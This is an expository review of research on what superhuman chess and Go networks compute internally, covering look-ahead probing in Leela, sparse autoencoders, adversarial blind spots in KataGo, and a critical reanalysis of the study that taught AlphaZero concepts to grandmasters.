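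One test of whether a chess network looks ahead uses puzzles with a single winning move. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook won't go there until White's next turn.

The main experiment used activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this made the original best move much less probable, the replaced activations had carried information the network needed. The researchers measured the drop in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original best move.

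Patching the square of the player's next move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 unrelated squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average. One attention head often carries information from the square of this later move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting that single connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the destination of the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained copy of the network.

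These results show that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, but the puzzles were far from typical. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Sacrifices were overrepresented among them, and the effects were smaller in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines. He found traces of the fifth and even the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although a probe could read the seventh only poorly. He also tested 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disrupting the squares in one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to evaluate alternatives as well as follow a single sequence. The mechanism varied greatly with the type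 of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere.

These findings complicate the rough check of switching off the search to see whether a network still favours a surprising move. Even if it does, the move could come from the network calculating a few moves ahead internally, which chess players already do, rather than from a concept that a grandmaster could learn.

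### Solutions that the network finds and drops

A network's final move can also be worse than one it computed in an earlier layer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output stage to the activations of earlier layers, to get the top-ranked move at each layer. They found thousands of puzzles in which the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output, sometimes even when that move was immediate checkmate.

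The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions, but the network's preference for safe moves grew in the late layers. The right moves were mostly checks and captures, often involving a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network replaced them with quiet ones. The network's forecast of the result, which is a separate output from its choice of move, rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the chosen move in 97 per cent of cases.

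To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues calculated a direction in the activations that reduces the weight on the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in that direction at a late layer. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions it had found in earlier layers but dropped. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. This is good evidence that caution was part of the problem. However, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Aggressive moves tend to work in puzzles, so some of the 71.7 per cent may come from making the network more aggressive in general rather than from restoring answers it had already found.

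People who study only such a network's preferred moves would miss some of what it has computed. Given enough time to search, the full engine recovers the solutions that the network drops, so people who study Leela's games would miss less.

### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation was an early attempt to find concepts without a list. The more common method now is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of features. It approximates a set of activations x as

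x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current position, and b is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so only a few features account for any one position. This is useful because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A person then looks at the positions where a feature is strongest and tries to work out what they have in common. With a probe the label comes first, and here it comes last.

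Board games are good for testing the method because a program can check many of the answers. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applied it to language models trained on chess and Othello. *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, a summary of the project, describes about 1,000 checkable properties of a board, from a knight on a particular square to a pinned piece. One feature marked positions where a player could capture en passant, a rare pawn capture that the autoencoder had not been trained to detect.

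Others have used the method on stronger networks. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) reports interpretable features linked to a chess network's plans. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used a transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. They found many features for forks, pins and other tactics, which were most active on the squares involved. But their network, Maia-3, predicts the moves of human players, so it is unlikely to contain ideas that humans lack. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions an attention head in the smallest version of Maia-3 that suppresses aimless knight moves.

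*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a recent Leela network, including its attention heads. Three chess players rated consistency on a scale from 1 to 5, giving transcoder features an average of 4.15 and the network's individual neurons an average of 2.05. The researchers also wrote rules for some features and checked them against positions. A feature for the opponent's knight matched its rule perfectly. For a tactic in which a check wins a rook or queen, the rule held in 71.5 per cent of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 11.6 per cent of the cases where the rule held. The rule was probably much broader than what the feature represents.

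They then studied a position where White can give mate by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and ranked a pawn capture higher. One feature marked squares that Black's rook defended. When Lin and colleagues switched it on at h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent, as it should if the rook could take the queen. When they switched off a feature that registered White's pawn on g2, which had nothing to do with the mate, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. Removing the pawn from the board had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. This is only one position, but the result fits the excessive caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in an older Leela network.

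The features that people can read are still mostly simple. The same three players gave the transcoder features only 2.25 out of 5 for complexity. Interpretation is also still limited to known concepts, because a person can name a feature only if they recognise what it stands for. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some features remain hard to interpret, and they can't say whether those are new chess ideas, errors in the approximation or patterns that people find hard to see on a board.

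Sparse autoencoders are not always worth using. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tried them on a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle game. Every interpretable feature they produced was already visible in one of the network's own channels, usually at least as clearly.

### What Go networks have yielded

Researchers have published less about the inside of Go networks, and the results are mixed. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how Leela Zero, a Go program related to Leela Chess Zero, evaluates ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single distant stone can decide the outcome. Only a very small share of the network's components are responsible for evaluating ladders. The network stores other information where no player would look for it. It uses the top edge of the board to store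 information about whether to pass, and a checkerboard pattern to store its estimate of who is winning.

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks KataGo's evaluation into interactions, which are contributions that each depend on a particular combination of stones. Relatively few interactions mattered, which favors a short explanation, but most of those extracted involved many stones. These are harder for a player to use than a rule about two stones, because a pattern that needs a dozen stones in exact places will almost never come up again. This gives some support to the pessimist's view that the skill has no short explanation, although dividing the evaluation differently might give simpler pieces.

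### Superhuman programs with blind spots

What a network has learned is not necessarily true. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs. It had learned to steer the game into an unusual kind of position, with a large group of stones arranged in a loop, that KataGo evaluates badly. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before it lost the group.

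People could copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the program's games and then won over 90 per cent of his own against a highly ranked KataGo bot, without computer help. Players had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. In a sense, this is a case of a person learning from a machine and then performing unaided, though there was only one learner and no comparison group. He learned mainly about Go programs, and the strategy would be little use against a person.

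Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the loop in one position and broke it in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels at layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. Looking inside the network helped to locate the mistake there, but only after someone had discovered it by playing.

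Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

| Defence | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the weakness to KataGo's training | An attacker won 56 per cent of games against a May 2024 version, even with a very large search |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender | An attacker trained with under 5 per cent of the defender's computing won 81 per cent at a moderate search setting, but only 4 per cent with eight times as much search |
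| Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer | An attacker won 78 per cent of games |

The defences worked well against known attacks, but new attackers found variations, mostly on the same loop, that human players would handle with little trouble. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. This is a clear example of H−M, knowledge that people have and the machine lacks. Teaching a student a concept vector for "safe group" taken from KataGo could therefore pass on the mistake.

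Extracted ideas need an independent check. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compares KataGo with perfect play on constructed endgame puzzles that another program can solve exactly. In chess, tablebases give exact results for positions with few pieces. Neither method works in the middle of a game, where the natural substitute is to check against a second strong program.

Agreement between programs trained in the same way is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they can all be wrong. People have used the same strategy to beat several other leading Go programs, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built shared the weakness even though it was trained only on games it played against itself. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never encounter the positions that would correct its mistakes. Medical networks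 trained on the same photographs can similarly share a shortcut.

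## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to improve human chess players by teaching them concepts extracted from AlphaZero's activations. They tested the concepts on a weaker version of the program, then taught those that passed to four of the best players in the world. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) was the first account of the project and includes a long appendix of puzzles and players' comments. The final version appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. All four players solved a larger share of puzzles after the lessons than before, but it is less clear that AlphaZero's concepts were the reason.

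### Comparing the chosen line with rejected ones

Training a linear probe requires labelled examples, which people can't provide for a concept they don't yet know. Schut and colleagues instead used AlphaZero's search, which chooses one line, a sequence of moves and replies, over others in any position. They assume that a concept underlies this choice and appears as a direction in the network's activations. For example, the activity of White's pieces might increase along the chosen line but stay the same along a rejected one.

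Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at step t of a rejected line. The method looks for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Many vectors meet this condition, so the method picks the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Minimising this sum tends to push most entries to zero, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it.

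Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer produced only three activations for each position:

| Step | Chosen line z⁺ | Rejected line z⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (6, 1, 4) | (4, 2, 4) | (2, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (7, 3, 3) | (5, 3, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |

The first activation is always higher in the chosen line, while the other two are higher at some steps and lower at others. The condition as printed in the paper also allows v = (0, 0, 0), which has the smallest possible norm but represents nothing, so a working version needs another constraint. One common fix is to require the chosen line to score higher by at least 1. The vector (1, 0.5, −0.2) then passes at all three steps, with a norm of 1.7. But (0.5, 0, 0) also passes, and its norm of 0.5 is the smallest of any vector that passes. The method would therefore return (0.5, 0, 0), and the concept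 would be whatever the first activation represents.

AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. For these cases, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the sequence, which narrows the range of possible vectors and makes v less likely to mix several ideas. They leave out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero may have picked between them arbitrarily.

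To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. They kept 3,974 positions in which the final version and an earlier version, rated 75 points lower, preferred different moves. The differences between the two versions must come from late in training, when AlphaZero was already very strong.

The extraction method will nearly always return a vector, even if there was no general reason for the choice of line, because it can adjust up to 16,384 entries to meet perhaps a few dozen inequalities. It does work for known concepts. The researchers tested it on 14 strategic themes, such as open files and knight outposts, from a standard set of chess test positions. The resulting vectors met the inequalities on 92 per cent of examples not used to find them. When the researchers shifted AlphaZero's activations towards a theme's vector, the network also solved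 more of that theme's puzzles, which suggests that it uses these directions when it picks a move. Neither check shows whether a vector with no human name is a concept, so the method relies heavily on the steps that follow.

### Filtering for concepts that can be taught

Schut and colleagues first kept only concepts that another AI could learn. They did this with prototypes, positions that show a concept clearly. A position counts as a prototype for v if v also scores AlphaZero's chosen line at least as high as a rejected one there, at every step. The test for each concept went as follows:

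1. Collect prototypes from AlphaZero's games and divide them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Go back through the saved versions of AlphaZero and take the latest one that agrees with the final version's preferred move on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. This is the student.
3. Train the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on the training set.
4. Count how often the two agree on the test set.

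In step 3, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum over all moves of p · log(p / q), where p is the final version's probability for a move and q is the student's. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal for every move.

A weak player will probably improve by studying anything with a strong one, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. Those students improved significantly less. In the published examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that AlphaZero took between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach by self-play.

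This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The paper gives that figure together with the rule for choosing a student, so it is hard to tell how many concepts were removed because the student could not learn them and how many because no saved version was weak enough on the concept to serve as the student.

### Filtering for concepts that are new

The remaining concepts could still be ones players have known for a century. To look for new ones, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and put the activations in two tables, one per source, with a row for each position. They calculated each table's rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to rebuild all its rows. If positions differed only in material and king safety, for instance, the rank would be 2, no matter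 how many rows the table had.

At layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, the activations had a rank of 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. At a later layer that helps choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. Schut and colleagues use rank as a rough measure of the number of concepts, and conclude that AlphaZero's games probably contain some that human games lack. The boards themselves had almost equal ranks, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans, which counts against the explanation that AlphaZero's games simply reach more varied positions.

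The comparison is only weak evidence. Rank counts every direction equally, so the 412 extra directions at layer 19 could be chess ideas or tiny variations that no player would care about. All the activations also come from a network trained on AlphaZero's own games, and that network may well draw finer distinctions among positions from such games. The human table reflects only what grandmasters play, which is less than what they know.

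For individual concepts, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector v from the first k directions of each table. If E(human, k) and E(AlphaZero, k) are the squared errors that remain, the novelty score is

E(human, k) − E(AlphaZero, k)

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games provide better building blocks for the concept. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would therefore pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter looks fairly lenient, because a concept could pass by a very small margin and because the vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, which probably biases the comparison in their favour.

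### Three phases

The preprint acknowledges the four grandmasters by name (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) but reports their results anonymously. Kramnik had co-written the earlier study that probed AlphaZero for human concepts, so at least one of them already knew the program's play well.

Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In Phase 1 they solved the puzzles unaided, to set a baseline. In Phase 2 they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's main line and a few alternatives. In Phase 3 they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to Phases 1 and 3 at random. The players worked at home, with two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour for the solutions, or about ten minutes to solve each puzzle and five to study each solution.

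The players received no verbal explanations and no labels showing which concept a puzzle belonged to, so they had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common. Chess coaches often teach a theme with a set of puzzles, but they normally name the theme. The researchers gave no verbal explanations partly because their method produces a vector and some positions but no description.

| Grandmaster | Solved in Phase 1 | Solved in Phase 3 |
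|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last entry may be a misprint, because the paper gives this player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, while 7 of 15 would make it 9. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### A concept that one player seemed to learn

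In one Phase 1 puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, where it is well developed and helps control the centre, as textbooks advise. AlphaZero moves it further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can attack it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as the grandmaster's, except that Black has made an extra pawn move, which seems to favour Black.

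The value of the move becomes clear a few moves later. In one line of AlphaZero's analysis, White lets Black take the queen for only a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points for six. White then continues developing pieces rather than attacking quickly. White stands better because the black king is vulnerable with Black's pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

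After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and added their own reason, that the pawn on h6 would give White's advancing pawns something to attack. This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3. In both solved puzzles, the answer was a quiet bishop move that restricted the opponent. One move tied a rook to defending a pawn before White began to play on the other side of the board, and the other stopped a pawn advance.

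It is hard to say what the concept is. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, which would cover a good deal of strong chess. They admit that what the puzzles have in common may not be obvious. Their graph of connections between new and known concepts links this one to space and to recapturing pieces. But according to the preprint, the graph contains 29 per cent of all possible connections, so a link to something as general as space is not very informative.

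*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's post on the website Lichess, uses the same puzzle to question how much anyone learned. The blogger thinks people often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. Players have long known how to provoke a pawn weakness. The new part was that the weakness justified giving up a queen four moves later, which takes calculation to discover. If the blogger is right, the grandmasters were limited more by their ability to calculate than by their knowledge.

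This seems a good explanation of why the grandmaster missed the move in Phase 1, but it explains the improvement less well, because two hours of puzzles and an hour of solutions are unlikely to make a world-class player calculate much better. The grandmaster might instead have learned which odd-looking moves were worth calculating. That is close to the researchers' conjecture that AlphaZero and people share many of the same ideas but differ in when they apply them.

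### A concept that another lesson failed to teach

The preprint also describes a failure with a concept that involves playing for space when behind in material. In the Phase 1 puzzle, White is a pawn down and AlphaZero pushes the pawn in front of its king to g4. The grandmaster found this move but missed the quiet queen move and slow pawn advance that should have followed. After seeing the solution, they described the plan accurately, saying that White was in no hurry because Black had no active moves.

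In the Phase 3 puzzle, AlphaZero is again a pawn down and does not try to win it back. It starts to advance another pawn on the far side of the board, from a4 to a6, to weaken Black's pawns. The grandmaster considered the first step but rejected it because Black could keep the extra pawn with a rook move. AlphaZero evaluates the rook as badly placed on that square and continues advancing the pawn. So the grandmaster could explain the idea in one position and saw the right move in another, but did not trust the idea enough to play the move.

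The researchers noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their Phase 3 comments but then chose a different one, perhaps because they fell back on familiar strategies. These answers received no credit. The scores may therefore understate what the grandmasters learned, although only the move played counts in a tournament too.

### Could the improvement be chance?

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 after them, an increase from 25 to 47 per cent. If every puzzle were an independent trial, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 50. The puzzles are not fully independent, because each player and each concept contributed several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Nearly half of the gain came from the first grandmaster. Without that player, the totals are 13 of 40 before and 19 of 39 after, and chance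 would produce such a difference about one time in seven.

The results by concept are similar. Scores changed on ten concepts, rising on eight and falling on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be at least eight rises in ten changes about one time in 18.

Schut and colleagues report much stronger evidence. They give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. A standard error estimates how much an average would typically vary if someone repeated the study, and 0.12 looks too small for the pattern they describe. The total gain was 11 puzzles. The least scattered way to get 11 from eight rises, three unchanged scores and two falls is:

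- five concepts up by two puzzles
- three concepts up by one
- three concepts unchanged
- two concepts down by one

The standard deviation of these changes is 1.14. Dividing it by the square root of 13, the number of concepts, gives a standard error of 0.32, and any other pattern would give a larger one. The main article does not list the change for each concept or explain how the researchers calculated 0.12, so that figure may measure something different. The average gain is still about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is decent evidence that scores really rose, but far from the near certainty that a standard error of 0.12 would imply.

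The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions. Large samples are hard to get because very few people play at the participants' level. The researchers gave each grandmaster different concepts, which let them try more concepts but meant that most were tested on only one person.

### What the lessons taught

If the improvement is real, the grandmasters could have learned the particular concepts, but they could also have learned something more general about the kind of moves AlphaZero tends to play or about the test.

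Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. In Phase 2, the players learned that AlphaZero had disagreed with them on three quarters of the puzzles. This gave them reason to be more suspicious of natural-looking moves in Phase 3, whatever concept the puzzle was meant to show. The researchers reply that top players routinely search for non-obvious ideas and are arguably harder to prime than weaker ones. That is plausible, but grandmasters are also very good at adapting to an opponent's style, and an hour with AlphaZero's solutions gave them a chance to adapt to AlphaZero's.

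The experiment with student networks makes this worry more serious. Students trained on one concept's prototypes improved more on that concept, according to the preprint, but they also got better at random positions from AlphaZero's games, so some of what they learned was general. The players may have picked up general lessons in the same way. The researchers noticed that AlphaZero gives material less weight than people do, switches readily between the two sides of the board, and will take a slow route to a win. A grandmaster could learn these general habits from the twelve solutions without identifying any of the three concepts behind them. The habits would be easier to learn than the concepts, because every solution would help to teach them, while each concept had only four unlabelled examples.

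The grandmaster study had no comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions, as the experiment with student networks did, so it cannot show whether the choice of puzzles mattered. It also had no group that studied the same puzzles without AlphaZero's solutions, which is the comparison that Michie's test of usable knowledge calls for. Without either group, the study supports the claim that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's analysis in an hour. The evidence for the stronger claim, that they learned the concepts the method extracted, is mostly the players' comments and a few well-chosen puzzles.

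Grandmasters who learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style would still have learned it from a machine, and it might be more useful than the specific concepts. But a coach could teach it without concept vectors, using any dozen positions where AlphaZero plays a surprising move.

### Agreeing with AlphaZero

The scoring also has a problem. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments showed no wrong reasoning. The second condition is a sensible guard against lucky guesses, but it requires someone to judge the comments, and the preprint does not state whether that person knew if an answer came from before or after the lesson.

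A grandmaster could also play a good move that didn't match AlphaZero's. The researchers checked AlphaZero's evaluation of each puzzle by having it play the position out against itself, and removed positions where the evaluation changed abruptly during play. They did not require the best move to be clearly better than the others, because this would have favoured sharp tactical puzzles over strategic ones, so some puzzles had several good answers. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved its rook to d1, while the grandmaster preferred e1 or a king move. The researchers concede that this puzzle taught nothing because there were many viable options.

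In another position, AlphaZero pushed a pawn that forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster agreed that the position was a draw but called the move "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could have played on without risk and given White a chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero trained against an opponent as strong as itself and learned nothing about how to get a weaker one to make mistakes. The grandmaster is surely right about games against people, and a player who learned to choose AlphaZero's move here would win fewer of them.

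A second strong chess program could have provided an independent check by estimating how much each move worsened the player's position. This would have given players credit for good moves that differed from AlphaZero's, and it would have caught any mistakes by AlphaZero. Superhuman programs can make such mistakes, as KataGo does when it misjudges looped groups of stones in Go.

### Later work

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the teaching experiment. An exact repeat would be difficult for outsiders. Schut and colleagues say they cannot share AlphaZero's code and games, which are proprietary, or the players' individual answers, which are private. But they have published all the prototypes they used with the grandmasters, so another team could teach from the same puzzles and add a comparison group.

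*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* applies the extraction method to Leela Chess Zero, though nobody taught the resulting features to players. The study trains an autoencoder on pairs of positions, one from the line that the search preferred and one from a worse line, to separate the features both positions share from those that differ. Some features looked meaningful, including one for piece safety and another for rook threats. But a probe that used all the features to tell good lines from bad ones was only a little better than guessing. When it labelled a position as part of the good line, it was right 58 per cent of the time. The difference between a chosen line and a rejected one is evidently a noisy signal, which fits the very high failure rate in the original study.

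Another open question is whether the concepts apply beyond standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. It examines a different network, which plays at about grandmaster level without search but drops close to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. A network can evidently play very well while relying on patterns specific to the usual starting position. Chess960 would also be a demanding test of AlphaZero's concepts, because a grandmaster who had learned a general idea should be able to use it there.

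Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for ideas that can be stated explicitly in code, without analyzing the network's activations. A language model writes short programs that each check whether a position has some property, such as a dangerous passed pawn. The researchers keep properties that appear more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a move, they choose the properties that best separate the positions it leads to from those that follow a weaker move.

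Their test of an explanation is stricter than any test Schut and colleagues applied directly to their vectors. It uses 24 unseen positions: eight where the good move has kept its advantage, eight that follow the weaker move, and eight where the player starts with the good move but later throws the advantage away. An explanation's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. When asked directly for explanations, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1 per cent. In one case, its explanation was just that the white queen stood on d1 and the black queen on a5, which fitted all the examples it had seen but did not explain why White was winning. With the new method, the model scored 29.6 per cent.

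The same danger applies to a vector that only has to satisfy a few dozen inequalities. Fifteen titled players compared the new explanations with the direct ones and preferred the new ones in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, though an even split is within the margin of error. Press and Golubev did not test whether reading the explanations improved anyone's play.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave 30 university students chess puzzles with or without a written plan and scored the final position by its estimated chance of winning. The students averaged 0.44 without a plan, 0.53 with one from a chess book and 0.51 with one a language model wrote from an engine's analysis. Perfect play would have scored 0.72. The students could read the plan while they played, so the scores with a plan measure assisted performance. The researchers did not test them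 later on new puzzles without a plan.

Cui and colleagues also tested how much concepts help without concrete moves, using language models as the players. OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.62 with no help, 0.61 with only the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", and 0.81 with a written plan based on the engine's moves. People may respond differently, but the result favours the decision to show the grandmasters AlphaZero's actual lines, since even perfect names for its concepts might not have helped them much.

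## How Go and chess players have changed since superhuman programs appeared

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for almost ten years without any concept vectors. Anyone with a good graphics card can run KataGo, enter a position, and see the top-ranked moves, each move's estimated chance of winning, and the predicted continuation. The program does not explain why a move is good. Professionals are not allowed to use a program during tournament games, so their moves show what they can do unaided. Databases hold millions of these moves, which lets researchers compare play before and after the programs arrived.

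### Seventy-one years of Go moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. The player's score was

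100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A player who chose KataGo's move scored 100. If KataGo's move would have left a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move left 49 per cent, the player scored 97.

Scores for the quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and superhuman programs became public in 2017. The typical move improved by about 0.6 percentage points of win rate.

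Shin and colleagues also found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. These departures had been coming later as the database grew, but they began to come earlier after the programs appeared. The departing moves improved by about 1.1 points, more than other moves did. They had been 0.6 points worse than other moves, and the difference shrank to 0.1. The paper's title attributes much of the overall improvement to novelty. But each game has only one such move among the 60, so by simple arithmetic these moves account for about 3 per cent of the improvement. Unusual moves may have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled better, but the analysis does not test this.

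### The case that players only memorised openings

A competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale argued in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (September 2025) that the same data suggest programs have had minimal impact on human performance. Go players begin most games with joseki, memorised standard sequences for one corner or side. The blogger estimates that a tournament player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and that later decisions usually matter more. On this view, professionals replaced their old joseki with the ones KataGo rates highest, so their play scored higher when KataGo evaluated it.

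The programs changed Go's joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, says that its successor AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human joseki during training, then dropped some of them for its own. Professionals studied the new sequences, which became standard in top competitions.

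Shin and colleagues had anticipated the objection. Suppose that a share p of a player's moves match KataGo's first choice and that the others lose an average of g percentage points. The average loss is then

(1 − p) · g

A player who only copies KataGo's first choices raises p but leaves g about the same. In the data, about 60 per cent of moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games had departed from all earlier ones by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just deviated from KataGo's preferred line.

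The blogger has good answers to these tests. A position can be new as a whole and still consist of familiar parts. If each of the four corners can hold any of ten well-known patterns, there are 10,000 combinations. One of the blogger's practice games became unique at move 7, yet up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Early positions also tend to have more than ten moves that KataGo rates almost equally, and players know many of them. A player who copies KataGo's second choice reduces g without needing to understand the move.

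*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, counting each player's moves separately. It found improvement in each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 of a game that lasts 216 on average, and no visible improvement after that. The blogger relies on this earlier study but goes too far in claiming that the improvement stops at move 60. The blogger also says that positions become more complex and interconnected after move 60, so memorised joseki are unlikely to explain all the progress between moves 60 and 100.

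### What a higher score is worth

KataGo's score is a reasonable measure of opening play, but it doesn't distinguish players who have become stronger from players who have adopted the moves KataGo rates highly, including any it rates wrongly. The flat scores before 2016 are some reason for suspicion, because Shin and colleagues had expected more improvement over those 66 years. Professional openings may have stagnated, or they may have improved in ways the score doesn't capture.

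Win rates also exaggerate small differences early in the game. White receives a few extra points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. On the blogger's computer, raising komi from 6.5 to 7.5 points lifts White's chance of winning from an empty board from 44 to 60 per cent. One point of territory is therefore worth about 16 percentage points. A gain of 0.6 percentage points on each of a player's first 30 moves adds up to 18 percentage points, only slightly more than the value of one point of territory.

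By comparison, a two-stone handicap is worth 18 or 19 points, according to Lantz's *Go Lives*. The Chinese program FineArt gives professionals that handicap in casual online games and still wins about 90 per cent of them. The conversion is rough because win rates don't add up exactly, but the comparison suggests that better openings have closed only a small part of the gap between professionals and programs, as pessimists about machine knowledge would expect.

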